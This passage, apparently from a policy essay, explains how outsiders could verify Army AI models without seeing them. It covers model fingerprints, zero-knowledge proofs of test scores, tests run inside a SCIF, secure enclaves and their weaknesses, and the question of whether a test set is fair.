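Checking whether two AI models match is much easier. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint of a model's file, and changing a single number in the model changes the fingerprint. If the Army published the fingerprint of each version it tested and each version it used, outsiders could see when the two differed without learning how either one works. This would partly solve the problem of AI changing quickly. It would also show whether the model on a classified network is the one the supplier tested. However, even harmless changes, such as compressing the model to fit on a drone, would alter the fingerprint.

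A zero-knowledge proof also shows how a model performed. Suppose the computer vision professor wants to test the tank-finding model without seeing it.

1. The Army publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the exact model but doesn't reveal it.
2. Only then does the professor send 300 labeled pictures, so the developers can't adjust the model to suit them.
3. The Army runs the model on its own secret network.
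4. It sends back a score, say 283 out of 300, and a proof that the committed model really earned that score on those pictures.
5. The professor checks the proof on an ordinary computer.

The proof is possible because a neural network computes its answer through a very long series of additions and multiplications. The Army's computer turns these into equations, and the professor's computer checks random combinations of them. A single incorrect step would almost certainly make the check fail.

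Researchers have shown that this works on real models. In 2022 Daniel Kang and colleagues produced proofs for a small image classifier that takes full-size photographs, roughly the kind of model a drone might carry. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported proofs for language models with 13 billion parameters. A proof for one pass through the model took just under 15 minutes on a single graphics chip and was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, 3,000 short test questions would take about 750 hours. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the test costs about $1,500, a trivial sum for the Pentagon. Newer methods are probably faster. But long answers need much more computation, the largest commercial models are far bigger, and an agent that uses other software takes many steps outside the model, which the proof wouldn't cover. No one appears to have publicly demonstrated such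 a proof for a military system.

### Running an outsider's test in a secure environment

A simpler way is to send the test to the model. The professor writes the test, cleared staff run it inside a SCIF, and only the score comes out. This works with a model of any size and costs almost nothing extra, but the professor has to trust the staff to run the right test on the right model.

Special hardware can reduce the trust required. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that hides programs and data even from the computer's owner and produces a signed record of which program it ran. An enclave could keep the professor's test pictures secret from the Army and the model secret from the professor. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, as a stand-in for a secret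 one. Enclaves typically slow a model down by only a few percent, so they are far more practical than cryptographic proofs for large commercial models.

Enclaves are also easier to break. In 2025 researchers extracted signing keys from enclaves with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, but that requirement would give the professor little protection, because the machine would be in the Army's own building. An Army office could in principle use this weakness to fake a result, whereas a cryptographic proof doesn't have it.

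Both approaches could also help with company secrecy, since a supplier could let an outsider test its model without revealing it. The outsider still wouldn't learn what data the model was trained on, unless the supplier also made a provable record of that data.

The score can also be secret. A 30 percent detection rate in snow is useful to an enemy, however the Army proves it. And if the professor could submit one picture at a time and see each answer, a few thousand pictures would reveal the model's weaknesses. The Army would have to limit the number of tests and release only totals, or perhaps only whether the model passed a threshold both sides agreed on beforehand.

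Judging whether the test was any good is harder. The professor's own pictures probably come from public sources and look nothing like the view from the Army's drone. The Army has the right pictures, but it could pick easy ones if left to make the selection. As a reasonable compromise, the professor could write the selection rule, such as 300 pictures from 300 different flights with at least 50 in snow, and the inspector general's staff could confirm that the Army followed it. Someone with a clearance would still have to check the labels, because a proof takes them as given, even if a bus is labeled as a tank.

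Even a good set of pictures tests only the model. The proof wouldn't show whether the drone is running that version of the model, whether an operator would notice a mistake in three seconds, or whether the enemy will use a different kind of netting next month.
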